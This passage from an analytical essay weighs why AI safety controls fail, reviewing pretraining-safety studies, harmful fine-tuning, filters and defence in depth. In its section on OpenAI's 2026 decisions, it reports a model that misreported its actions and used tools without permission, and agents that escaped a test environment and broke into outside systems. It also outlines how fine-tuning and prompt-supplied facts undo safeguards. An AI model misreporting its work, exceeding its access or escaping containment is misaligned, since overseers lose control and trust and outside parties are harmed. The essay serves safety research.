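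They then pretrained other models normally on the first half or the first 90 percent of the text, and used the markers only for the rest. The model with markers throughout produced 1.3 personal details, such as names and phone numbers, per thousand characters, compared with 1.8 for the model with markers in the second half and 2.3 for the one with markers in the last tenth. An automated attacker needed ten rounds against the model with markers throughout to do as well as it did in one round against a model given the markers late, though the attacker was still improving when the test ended.

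Starting earlier worked better here, but the model that started earliest also saw two to ten times as many markers. Korbak and colleagues link the benefit to the quantity of feedback. They did not test whether the benefit would last through chat training or later fine-tuning.

### SafeLM

In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues built a larger model, SafeLM, with 1.7 billion weights. They scored web documents from 0 (harmless) to 5 and had another language model rewrite those that scored 1 to 3. For example, one web page showed a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota with almost no comment. The rewritten version was a conversation in which a parent explains this painful history to a child. The researchers turned the worst documents into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and says why, and into articles about the ethics of the subject.

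The team also scattered a warning marker through harmful text. When the finished model writes, a procedure called SafeBeam can compare several possible continuations and discard the half most likely to lead to the marker.

For comparison, the researchers pretrained a model of the same design on unmodified text. After the same chat and refusal training, both models refused nearly every harmful request. They differed only after further fine-tuning on school maths problems. The table shows how often models pretrained on different text then answered harmful requests.

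| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Harmless and rewritten documents | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus articles about ethics | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning markers | 8.4% |

SafeLM therefore kept its advantage after both ordinary post-training and harmless fine-tuning. When the team introduced the warning markers only during post-training, the final figure was about 30 percent instead of 8. This favours introducing them earlier, although the amount of marked text also differed.

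Safety pretraining did not protect SafeLM against deliberate attack. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on harmful examples, and it then answered more than 75 percent of harmful requests, as an ordinary model did.

### Why some toxic text can help

The second row of the table is surprising because the model pretrained only on harmless documents did worse than the one pretrained on everything. Maini and colleagues suggest that it had never learned what harmful text looks like, so it could not learn how to respond to it.

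Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They pretrained models with about a billion weights on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The posts made up between 0 and 25 percent of the total. They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. The table shows toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100.

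| Correction | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering shifts the model's internal numbers away from the direction that represents toxicity while it writes. The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic at first than the model trained without it, but less toxic after every correction. Strong steering made it noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, while weak steering did almost no damage. When more than 10 percent of the training text came from 4chan, the benefit of steering began to shrink.

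The proposed explanation is that a network stores more concepts than it has independent directions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap for concept i as

E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, over every other concept j

Here v_i is a vector of length 1 in the direction of concept i. If E_i is 0.8, pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also pushes it 0.8 units along the direction of some unrelated concept. In a toy network representing 12 patterns in 4 dimensions, rare patterns overlapped most with others, and the overlap fell as the researchers added examples. A model trained on more toxic text may therefore represent toxicity more separately, so that developers can suppress it with less damage. Probes did detect toxic text somewhat more accurately inside the model trained on 4chan data.

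### Removing knowledge of biological threats

Removal works much better when the target is a set of facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological weapons. Their stricter filter deleted every document with at least two terms from a list of technical words, about 8 percent of the main pretraining text. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computation as training.

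The filtered models did no better than chance on the WMDP biology questions when they had to judge each possible answer separately. The test excluded questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. On the original test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent. Filtering did not measurably reduce the models' general knowledge.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of text about the forbidden subjects. The filtered models still resisted this training after 10,000 steps, whereas earlier defences had failed within several hundred. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles did not bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal numbers when it processes text about a chosen subject. None of the models had received chat training, so the experiment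 does not show how filtering interacts with ordinary post-training.

The full attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so computing power is not much of an obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to get. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, even though they contain only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. The difficulty of getting such material might stop an amateur but not a government.

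An attacker can also put the missing knowledge in the prompt. When the researchers gave the filtered models a scientific abstract that contained the answer, the models used it well. A filtered model with a search tool could use the text it finds in the same way. The researchers note that anyone with such a tool could read the material without the model, although a novice might still need help understanding it. Adding circuit breaking blocked this attack, but no combination of defences withstood both supplied text and fine-tuning.

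The same gap could be useful in a closed product, where a company could connect the model to a database of sensitive biology for verified researchers and withhold the database from everyone else.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that removal worked here because a precise scientific fact comes from a small number of documents, and a model that was not trained on them cannot easily infer it. Removal may have failed for SafeLM because a tendency to insult people or comply with criminals requires no rare knowledge, so a model can learn it from almost any text. They present this explanation as speculation, but it fits both sets of results.

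### Harmful answers from harmless text

A model can regain even facts that were removed from its training data if it can infer them from what remains. Li and colleagues showed this in *Beyond Safe Data* with an invented world of drugs and their effects, which let them control everything a small model was trained on. Stating that a drug can cause heart failure is a useful warning, but naming a drug when someone asks for something that causes heart failure is harmful.

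Researchers deleted every harmful statement from the pretraining data but kept the warnings. After refusal training, the model still gave harmful answers to 30.6 percent of requests when an attacker supplied the opening of the answer, and to 43.2 percent after fine-tuning on harmless data. It had learned to produce harmful answers by reversing the warnings. Deleting the warnings as well nearly eliminated the harmful answers, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73 to 54 percent.

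Their alternative, safety reflection, keeps the text, but a program inserts a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" after every hundred words or so. The text stops after an unsafe verdict, so the model learns to stop there too. In the invented world, the method reduced the two figures to 7.6 and 2.2 percent without reducing accuracy.

The researchers then pretrained a model with 1.7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of real web text with these verdicts, and kept using verdicts in post-training. The model recognised 91 percent of unsafe answers, compared with 80 percent for a model trained with verdicts only in post-training, but it also raised slightly more false alarms. After harmful fine-tuning, it answered only 7 percent of harmful requests.

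That result depends on the company keeping control of the model, because the researchers mixed about 30 of their own training examples into the attacker's data and made every answer begin with a verdict. Without these measures, the model answered 79.5 percent of harmful requests after harmful fine-tuning and about 21 percent after harmless fine-tuning. Safety reflection therefore suits a company that sells fine-tuning as a service, but it does not solve the problem for open-weight models.

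### Stories about well-behaved AI

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues studied what a model learns from reading about AI. They pretrained four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, and tested them on 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. For about two-thirds of the scenarios, the researchers had generated thousands of articles, stories and lectures in which an AI faces a similar choice. These made up about 1 percent of the training text for two of the models. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before post-training.

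| Pretraining text | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 45 to 9 percent may reflect familiarity with the test scenarios, since the model had read about 2,800 documents on each one. The last column is better evidence because the researchers wrote no documents for those scenarios, although the same AI model wrote both sets of questions from similar sources.

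The benefit remained after ordinary post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good stories chose the bad action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the unmodified model. The benefit also remained after harmless fine-tuning, though average ability was 2 to 4 percentage points lower. But the stories did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts to misbehave more widely.

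These models were too weak for long tasks, so Tice and colleagues could only measure which action a model picked from a list. A model might choose the honest option from a list and still deceive someone during real work.

The researchers also varied when they added the stories. Models trained on them throughout pretraining chose the bad action 13.2 percent of the time after post-training. Models trained on them only in a short extra stage at the end of base-model training, with about a tenth as much of this text, chose it 15.2 percent of the time. If safety controls were weak mainly because they are added late, the second group should have done much worse.

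### Giving a finished model the same protection

A developer who wants SafeLM's protection would normally have to repeat pretraining. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, instead used SafeLM to train models that had already finished pretraining. The model being trained, called the student, writes an answer to a safety-related prompt. At each position in the answer, SafeLM calculates the probability of each possible next token, and the training program moves the student's probabilities towards SafeLM's. Because the student writes the answer, the training corrects mistakes that the student actually makes.

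The table shows how often the students answered harmful requests after fine-tuning on maths, compared with the same models after ordinary safety training. SafeLM itself answered 0.8 percent of these requests.

| Student | Ordinary safety training | Training with SafeLM |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion weights | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 18.7% | 11.6% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 16.7% | 11.9% |

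When the small student learned from answers written by SafeLM instead of from corrections to its own answers, the figure was 15.5 percent, slightly worse than with ordinary training. So how a developer trains a finished model can matter a great deal.

The students also kept their abilities, which is useful because SafeLM is a weak model. It scored 26.6 percent on a general knowledge test where guessing would score 25, while SmolLM2 with ordinary safety training scored 49.6. Safety pretraining may not be the cause of this gap, because SmolLM2's developers trained it on about 11 trillion tokens, far more than SafeLM received.

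Harmful fine-tuning soon removed the protection the small student had gained from its teacher. When 10 percent of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, the student answered 51 percent of harmful requests, compared with 57.4 percent after ordinary safety training. At 20 percent, that difference disappeared, but SafeLM itself still answered only 23.2 percent of harmful requests.

Shang and colleagues also used one of the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models to suppress biological knowledge in a finished model with 7 billion weights. When they then fine-tuned the finished model on maths, its score on the WMDP biology questions rose by less than one point, compared with eight points when they had used a standard unlearning method instead. The maths problems contained no biology, so this does not show that the knowledge was gone.

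All these students received their protection late, so it is a retrofitted control. Part of SafeLM's durability must therefore come from something developers can add afterwards. The rest may have failed to transfer because it depends on early training or because the transfer method is imperfect.

### Is the earliest start the best?

Some of SafeLM's developers ran the most direct test of timing within pretraining. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) gave three models with 1.7 billion weights each the same kinds of rewritten text, refusals and markers, starting at the beginning of pretraining, after 20 percent of it or after 60 percent. Until then, each model trained only on harmless text. A fourth model trained only on harmless text throughout.

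With ordinary text generation, starting after 20 or 60 percent of pretraining gave the safest base and chat models. Starting at 20 percent also gave the best protection after fine-tuning on maths. The base model trained only on harmless text was the least safe. With SafeBeam, starting immediately usually worked best, probably because the model had trained longer on the warning markers, but later starts gave better resistance to automatically optimised jailbreaks.

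Starting later meant fewer safety examples, so quantity alone cannot explain why it sometimes worked better. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need to learn basic language and facts before it can absorb safety lessons properly. They did not compare starting after 60 percent of pretraining with using the same material in post-training, so their results do not show whether post-training is too late.

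The experiments give only limited support to the idea that safeguards are weak because they are added late. Adding safety during pretraining usually helped, but often with far more safety material, and in two studies much of the benefit could still be gained at or after the end of pretraining. Removing knowledge is the clear exception, because developers have to filter text before the model is trained on it, and afterwards their remaining option is unlearning.

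### The practical difficulties

A filter covers only the dangers its developer expected. If tests showed that a model trained on data filtered for biology was dangerously good at hacking, the developer would have to filter the data again and repeat pretraining. Each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours on a single high-end chip. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $40,000 for a model far smaller than the leading ones. Text added in a short final stage is much easier to revise, which is one reason their results from adding it late matter.

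Filters also delete useful text. In the last stage of pretraining, O'Brien and colleagues' word list flagged 9.4 percent of documents, but a classifier that checked the flagged ones would have deleted only 5 percent of all documents. The word list alone would have removed a lot of acceptable science. Better classifiers can reduce such errors, but not when the same document has both good and bad uses.

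The models in these pretraining experiments had between 124 million and 6.9 billion weights, and the leading models are much larger and more capable. A stronger model might reconstruct filtered knowledge from what remains, just as the small model in the invented world reversed its warnings. But Ji and colleagues found that larger models reverted faster towards their pretrained behaviour, which would make good pretraining more valuable. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies mentioned filtering, but none explained precisely what they had removed or how well it had worked.

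### From "model training" to "model raising"

Aydin and colleagues want to redesign pretraining much more thoroughly. They call their proposal "model raising", by analogy with bringing up a child, and it has five parts:

- All the training text would come from the viewpoint of one continuing "I". Instead of the bare text of *Moby Dick*, the model would read an account by someone who is reading *Moby Dick* today.
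- Facts would appear as experiences. A kind grandfather might explain forestry while also teaching care for the land.
- The "I" would take part in conversations as a student, friend or relative.
- The text would progress from simple subjects to difficult ones, including ethical dilemmas.
- The text would reflect chosen values from the first token.

They expect this to tie knowledge and values together so closely that an attacker could not easily separate them. They also acknowledge some drawbacks. The developer has to choose the values at the start, and businesses may prefer a neutral base model they can adapt. Rewriting so much text would require an existing language model, but they argue that its weak safeguards would not matter because nobody would be attacking it during the rewriting.

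Researchers have tried methods similar to some parts of the proposal. SafeLM's developers had a language model produce about 100 billion tokens of rewritten text, so large-scale rewriting is possible. Sam and colleagues' results give some support to starting with simpler, harmless material, but they are evidence against always beginning safety lessons at the first token. Tice and colleagues showed that stories about AI can influence a model's choices, but their stories did not require a single narrator and worked almost as well when introduced late. The effect of the late stories is evidence against Aydin and colleagues' suggestion that it may be too late for deep alignment by the end of pretraining.

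None of these experiments tested the central claim, that a continuing "I" makes values harder to remove. To test it, researchers could pretrain two models on the same facts and values, written as first-person experience for only one of them, and then fine-tune both on the same harmful examples.

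## Why added controls fail: the explanations compared

The nine cases differ in when developers added a control, where it operated, what worked against it and how people measured its success. The table lists these differences alongside each outcome.

| Case | When developers added the control | Where it operates | What works against it | How people measured success | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
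| Expert systems | MYCIN: while writing the rules. ELEKTRA: from the start | MYCIN: in the rules. ELEKTRA: in a separate channel | Accidents and unusual cases | Specialists' ratings; years of service | MYCIN could not make exceptions; railways kept buying ELEKTRA |
| Image classifiers | Mostly after training | In the weights or around the classifier | Researchers who attack on purpose | Accuracy under attack; proofs | Most defences failed; two kinds gave partial protection |
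| Tesla's Autopilot | After release, then again after crashes | Sensors and warnings in the car | Drivers who trust it too much | Crash reports | Crashes continued; the recall's effect is unknown |
| Refusal training | After pretraining | In the weights | Users who reword requests | Share of harmful requests answered | Models refuse plain requests; persuasion sometimes works |
| Fine-tuning and unlearning | After pretraining | In the weights | Anyone who retrains the model, even by accident | Harmful answers after retraining | A few examples undo most safeguards |
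| Filters | After training | Around the model | Attackers who adapt | Jailbreaks per attempt; hours of expert work | Attacks take longer; experts still succeed |
| Claude Fable 5 | Before release, then again after a bypass | Mostly around the model | Skilled attackers | Competitions and outside tests | One narrow bypass; many harmless requests blocked |
| Grok | After public harm | On some routes to the image model | Ordinary users with simple requests | Counts of public images | Fewer public images; private use continued |
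| Safety in pretraining | During pretraining | In the training text | Retraining; facts supplied in a prompt | Tests on small models | Removing facts worked better than teaching behaviour |

Several of these features change together, so the table alone is not enough to identify a cause. ELEKTRA's engineers, for example, planned their check early but also had no attackers to resist. A more useful approach is to work out what should happen if an explanation is right, then look for cases where it did not happen.

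### Explanations based on the control itself

A control may fail because its designers recorded a rule without the reason for it. Such a rule should work in routine cases but fail when someone needs an exception. MYCIN's ban on tetracycline for young children fits this explanation. An early Claude model fits it more loosely: it refused harmless questions inside a role-play, apparently because it had learned to avoid the format. ELEKTRA's rules also lacked reasons, but they worked because railways rarely need exceptions.

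Another possibility is that a system's weakness comes from the same patterns as its skill. Removing the weakness should then reduce its skill, and the system should stay vulnerable if a defence is only placed around it. Most image classifiers fit this explanation. Language models that can be persuaded also fit, because persuasion works on them only as a result of developers wanting them to respond to reasons. The image generator that gave an unmodified classifier provable protection fits less well. Grok does not fit, because its image model did what people asked.

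Some controls work as designed but suit their users badly. If a control fails for this reason, even cooperative users will defeat it, and changing their task will help more than improving the sensor. Autopilot is the clearest example. The explanation also partly applies to Fable 5's filter, which obstructed security staff doing legitimate work. It cannot explain the attacks on image classifiers, which came from researchers looking for weaknesses.

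A filter can also fail because it is weaker than the model it guards and misses disguised requests that the model can interpret. If so, larger filters should catch more, as Anthropic's did, and probes should do well for their size because they use the model's own calculations, which they do. But ELEKTRA's check worked despite being simpler than the system it guarded, since checking a command is easier than choosing one. This explanation also doesn't account for Grok, whose users didn't need to disguise their requests.

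Most safeguards for language models leave the dangerous capability in the weights. A small, unrelated intervention should therefore bring it back, as fine-tuning did after unlearning, and only safeguards that remove the capability should last. Filtering biology documents out of the pretraining data did last much longer. Fable 5 fits this explanation because it had the same weights as Mythos 5, and Grok fits because its image model remained available through the app. The explanation doesn't cover MYCIN and Autopilot, which had no hidden ability to unlock.

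If lateness itself is the problem, the same safety material should last longer when a model learns from it earlier. Warning markers worked better when used from the start of pretraining, but starting earlier also meant the model saw more of them. Stories about well-behaved AI worked almost as well when added late, and a patch added after customers' fine-tuning restored nearly all refusals. Adding controls late has a clearer effect when it rules out an option, such as filtering the pretraining data.

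### Why companies leave safety until late

The organisational explanation is that competition, release deadlines and the low price of a late fix lead companies to spend too little on safety beforehand. Unlike the preceding explanations, it can explain why a company would omit a safeguard it could easily have built.

A company that delays a product can lose customers to rivals, while much of the harm from an unsafe product falls on people who never bought it. Deadlines add to the pressure to release, because a launch has a date and a safety review could always run longer. Staff who want to wait have to weigh expected sales against harm that may never happen. Late fixes, such as Tesla's software update or Anthropic's newest filter, also look cheap, but their price excludes any harm that happens before the fix.

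Invented figures show how these pressures combine. Suppose an early safeguard costs $10 million and delays a release by a month, during which rivals take $40 million of sales. A later fix costs only $2 million, but waiting carries a 10 percent chance of an accident that does $1 billion of damage, of which the company would pay $100 million.

| | Early safeguard | Late fix |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the company | $10m + $40m = $50m | $2m + 10% of $100m = $12m |
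| Cost to the company if rivals must wait too | $10m | $12m |
| Cost including all the damage | At most $50m | $2m + 10% of $1bn = $102m |

The company does better by adding the safeguard later, even though the public does worse. If its rivals also have to delay their releases, the company no longer loses sales by building the safeguard early, and doing so becomes the cheaper choice. Making the company pay for more of the damage would have a similar effect.

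Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use the term "safety tax" for whatever a developer gives up to make a system safe. A higher tax gives developers a stronger incentive to avoid it. Their extreme example is a rule against building anything more capable than the AI of 2010. Those systems could not cause a catastrophe, but so many people would gain from breaking the rule that it would not last.

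Customers might eventually correct the problem by demanding safer products, especially as they give AI more important work. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak partly agrees but thinks markets adapt too slowly. For example, specialists knew in 1996 that MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file, had weaknesses. Practical attacks followed in 2004, yet many systems still used MD5 in 2020.

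Grok fits the organisational explanation best, since X could probably have had a crude block ready at launch. Autopilot fits too, because other carmakers had chosen stronger monitoring. But the researchers who defended image classifiers had no product to launch, and most of their defences failed anyway. Anthropic blocked many harmless requests from paying customers, which a company interested only in quick sales would avoid.

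### OpenAI's decisions in 2026

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a useful test because it seems to go against the company's commercial interest. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*, 2026).

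The model had done worse at reporting its actions truthfully and at staying within its task, sometimes using outside tools and services without permission (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, 2026). Jain told the Associated Press that it had also become more persistent, a strength that OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). Persistence helps a model finish long tasks, but it may also lead the model to work around limits. The unauthorised behaviour may therefore have come partly from the greater persistence, as the explanation based on learned weaknesses would predict.

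Shelving the model had drawbacks for OpenAI. Jackson (2026) notes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that some users promised to switch to Anthropic, and that the news came the day before OpenAI's developer conference. Anthropic released a new model, Sonnet 5.5, the same day, according to 吕 (2026) in *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级*.

But releasing it had also become riskier. OpenAI's agents had recently escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had also entered Australian government systems without permission. Investors were reacting badly to such news, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. OpenAI also had other products to sell, since it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before.

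The decision therefore counts against the claim that companies always release first. It does not rule out the broader claim that companies respond to costs, because the cost of a failure had risen. Almost any decision can be explained by costs afterwards, so a fair test would need an estimate of the costs before the company decides.

OpenAI also made the decision alone. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees them. Jackson praises the choice to shelve the model but argues that governments should make such decisions, because a competitor under the same pressure might choose differently.

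### Reviews before release

OpenAI has since moved some of its controls earlier. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. OpenAI now trains models without internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, 2026).

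These controls operate while OpenAI is still creating the capability, but most of them contain the model without changing what it learns. OpenAI also added them in response to problems. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for slowing down in August: the Hugging Face incident and early signs that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI confirmed the second in September, when it rated Astra "Critical" for hacking, the first model to reach that level (*Path to Astra*). That month it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access.

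Its written rules were stricter than this history suggests. The *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, already required safeguards during the development of any model at the Critical level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found similar commitments by other companies to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards are ready. These commitments show that companies understand the problem, but a company still has to notice the ability in time and accept the consequences of stopping.

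On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* accepts that these arguments cannot yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity. Two months later, the company called for shared limits across the industry. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it said that a developer holding back alone can lose ground and that its own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI's own account is therefore close to the organisational explanation, though shared limits would also slow its rivals.

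### The companies' case for releasing in stages

Companies also release models gradually because they cannot find every fault beforehand. When Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5, it said that no set of tests reliably catches every failure, so outside evaluation and safeguards during use are also necessary. It gave the model protections against hacking that it had previously kept for stronger models. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four steps, from the smallest version to the largest, so that people could study the effects of each version before the next was released.

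This reasoning is sound when early harm is small, visible and reversible. It is much weaker for open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release, and for a product that can do great harm in its first days, as Grok's image editing did.

A company that releases in stages to learn should start with a small group, watch what happens and wait for the results before expanding. Anthropic took the first step when it limited Mythos 5 to organisations that protect important software, whereas X offered Grok's image editing free to users across the network. The two launches suggest that "releasing in stages" can mean taking a real precaution or simply deciding to fix problems later.

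### Failures get more attention

A sceptic could reply that added controls only look bad because bypassed filters make news, while blocked requests usually leave no public trace. Suppose 100 of 1,000 controls fail. If researchers and journalists describe half of the failures but only 2 percent of the successes, they will publish 50 accounts of failure and 18 of success. Almost three-quarters of the published cases will be failures, even though 90 percent of the controls work.

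This affects several of the nine cases. The Autopilot investigation, for instance, examined crashes but not the times when a warning made a driver look up. Grok became a case only because the harm was so public.

Selection cannot explain all the failures, because some researchers chose what to test before they knew the results. Most of the image-classifier defences from one conference failed, as did every model in the broadest fine-tuning study. But those studies measured whether a determined attacker could succeed, and most users never try to break the controls.

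The sceptic can also point out that built-in safety fails. Harmful fine-tuning defeated SafeLM, and text in the prompt could supply the biological knowledge that filtering had removed. Critics of added controls should compare them with the built-in safety that developers have actually achieved, which is often expensive and incomplete too.

### When two safeguards fail together

Another reply is that defence in depth makes up for the weakness of each safeguard. If two safeguards each miss 5 percent of harmful requests, the share that gets past both is 5 percent times the fraction of the first safeguard's misses that the second also misses.

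| Share of the first safeguard's misses that the second also misses | Harmful requests that get past both |
|---|---|
| 5% (independent failures) | 0.25% |
| 25% | 1.25% |
| 50% | 2.5% |
| 100% (the same failures) | 5% |

Out of a million harmful requests, 2,500 would get through in the first row and 50,000 in the last. If a second safeguard missed 20 percent of requests, but independently of the first, 1 percent would get past both. That safeguard would be a better addition than one that missed 5 percent overall and half of what the first had missed, even though it would be much worse alone. Dung and Mai therefore recommend that researchers often favour methods that fail in different circumstances, even if those methods are less reliable.

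One analysis covers seven methods of making AI systems safe and seven general conditions that could defeat them. The conditions include a sudden jump in ability, a model that pretends during training to share its developers' goals, and collusion between AI systems. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is vulnerable to five of the seven conditions. Two other methods that fit easily into current training, using feedback from another AI and training a strong model under a weaker supervisor, are vulnerable to the same five and to collusion.

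The methods with fewer shared weaknesses tend to require greater sacrifices, such as lower capability. For example, "Scientist AI", a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own, would probably be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. Competition delays safety work and, if Dung and Mai are right, also pushes companies towards methods that require smaller sacrifices but are likely to fail together.

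They see more promise in combining two methods with different weaknesses. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, who may discover that one is deceiving people. Representation engineering changes a model's internal numbers directly and does not depend on a judge. Nobody has shown that debate works in a leading model, and both methods could still fail if a model learned the wrong thing from its safety training.

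Dung and Mai drew their conclusions by reasoning about the methods, not by measuring how often the methods fail together. Their ratings are also uncertain. For example, they rate a method in which people divide tasks among weaker AI systems as resistant to deception in their table, but call it prone to deception in their text. They left out monitoring and other outside controls, which they consider promising because these work differently from the methods they rated.

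Tests of outside controls have had mixed results. Combining a probe with a classifier helped Anthropic, but adding more filters did not solve prompt injection. Average miss rates can also understate the risk, because an attacker can search for a request that every layer misses rather than sending requests at random.

Detection is a useful addition because an attacker has to escape it on every attempt. Barak compares it to a burglar alarm, which he considers more important than the lock. Suppose 5 percent of attempts get past a filter and monitoring detects 10 percent of all attempts. An attacker needs 20 attempts on average to succeed, and the chance that all 20 go unnoticed is about 12 percent. Detection helps only if the company investigates the alerts and can stop the attacker, which it cannot do once the attacker has downloaded the model.

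### Telling the explanations apart

Many of these explanations can be true together. Commercial choices may explain why Grok had so few limits at first, while the capability left in its image model explains why restricting one account did not stop private use. They conflict mainly when they predict different results from the same fix.

It is hard to tell whether a safeguard failed because it was added late or because the capability remained, since late safeguards usually leave the capability in place. Researchers could separate these explanations by pretraining four models, two with some dangerous knowledge and two without it. One model in each pair would receive a set of safety examples during pretraining, and the other would receive the same set afterwards. The researchers would then fine-tune all four on the same harmful examples, which should not teach the missing knowledge. The two models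 with early safety training should resist this fine-tuning best if timing matters most, while the two without the knowledge should resist it best if the remaining capability matters most.

Researchers could give a filter as much computing power as the model and access to the model's internal numbers. If disguised requests then stopped working, the original filter had been too weak. If attackers could still find wordings that fooled both the filter and the model, the problem would more likely lie in what the two networks had learned.

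Tesla's unpublished figures could help show which explanation applies to Autopilot. A large fall in crashes per mile on similar roads after the recall would suggest that weak monitoring had been the main problem. If the update did make monitoring stricter but the crash rate changed little, poor fit with the driver's task would become a more likely explanation.

If the organisational explanation is right, more time and money should fix many failures, whereas a weakness tied to the skill itself should persist or return. GPT-6.1 Astra is a natural test, because OpenAI plans to build later models from the same base model while working on the faults. Better scores on the tests that the shelved model failed would not be enough to show that the faults were fixed. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford warned in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that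 training a model to do better on those tests may leave the underlying problem in place. Outside testers would need to find that later models stay within their instructions on new tasks without losing the persistence that made GPT-6.1 Astra useful.
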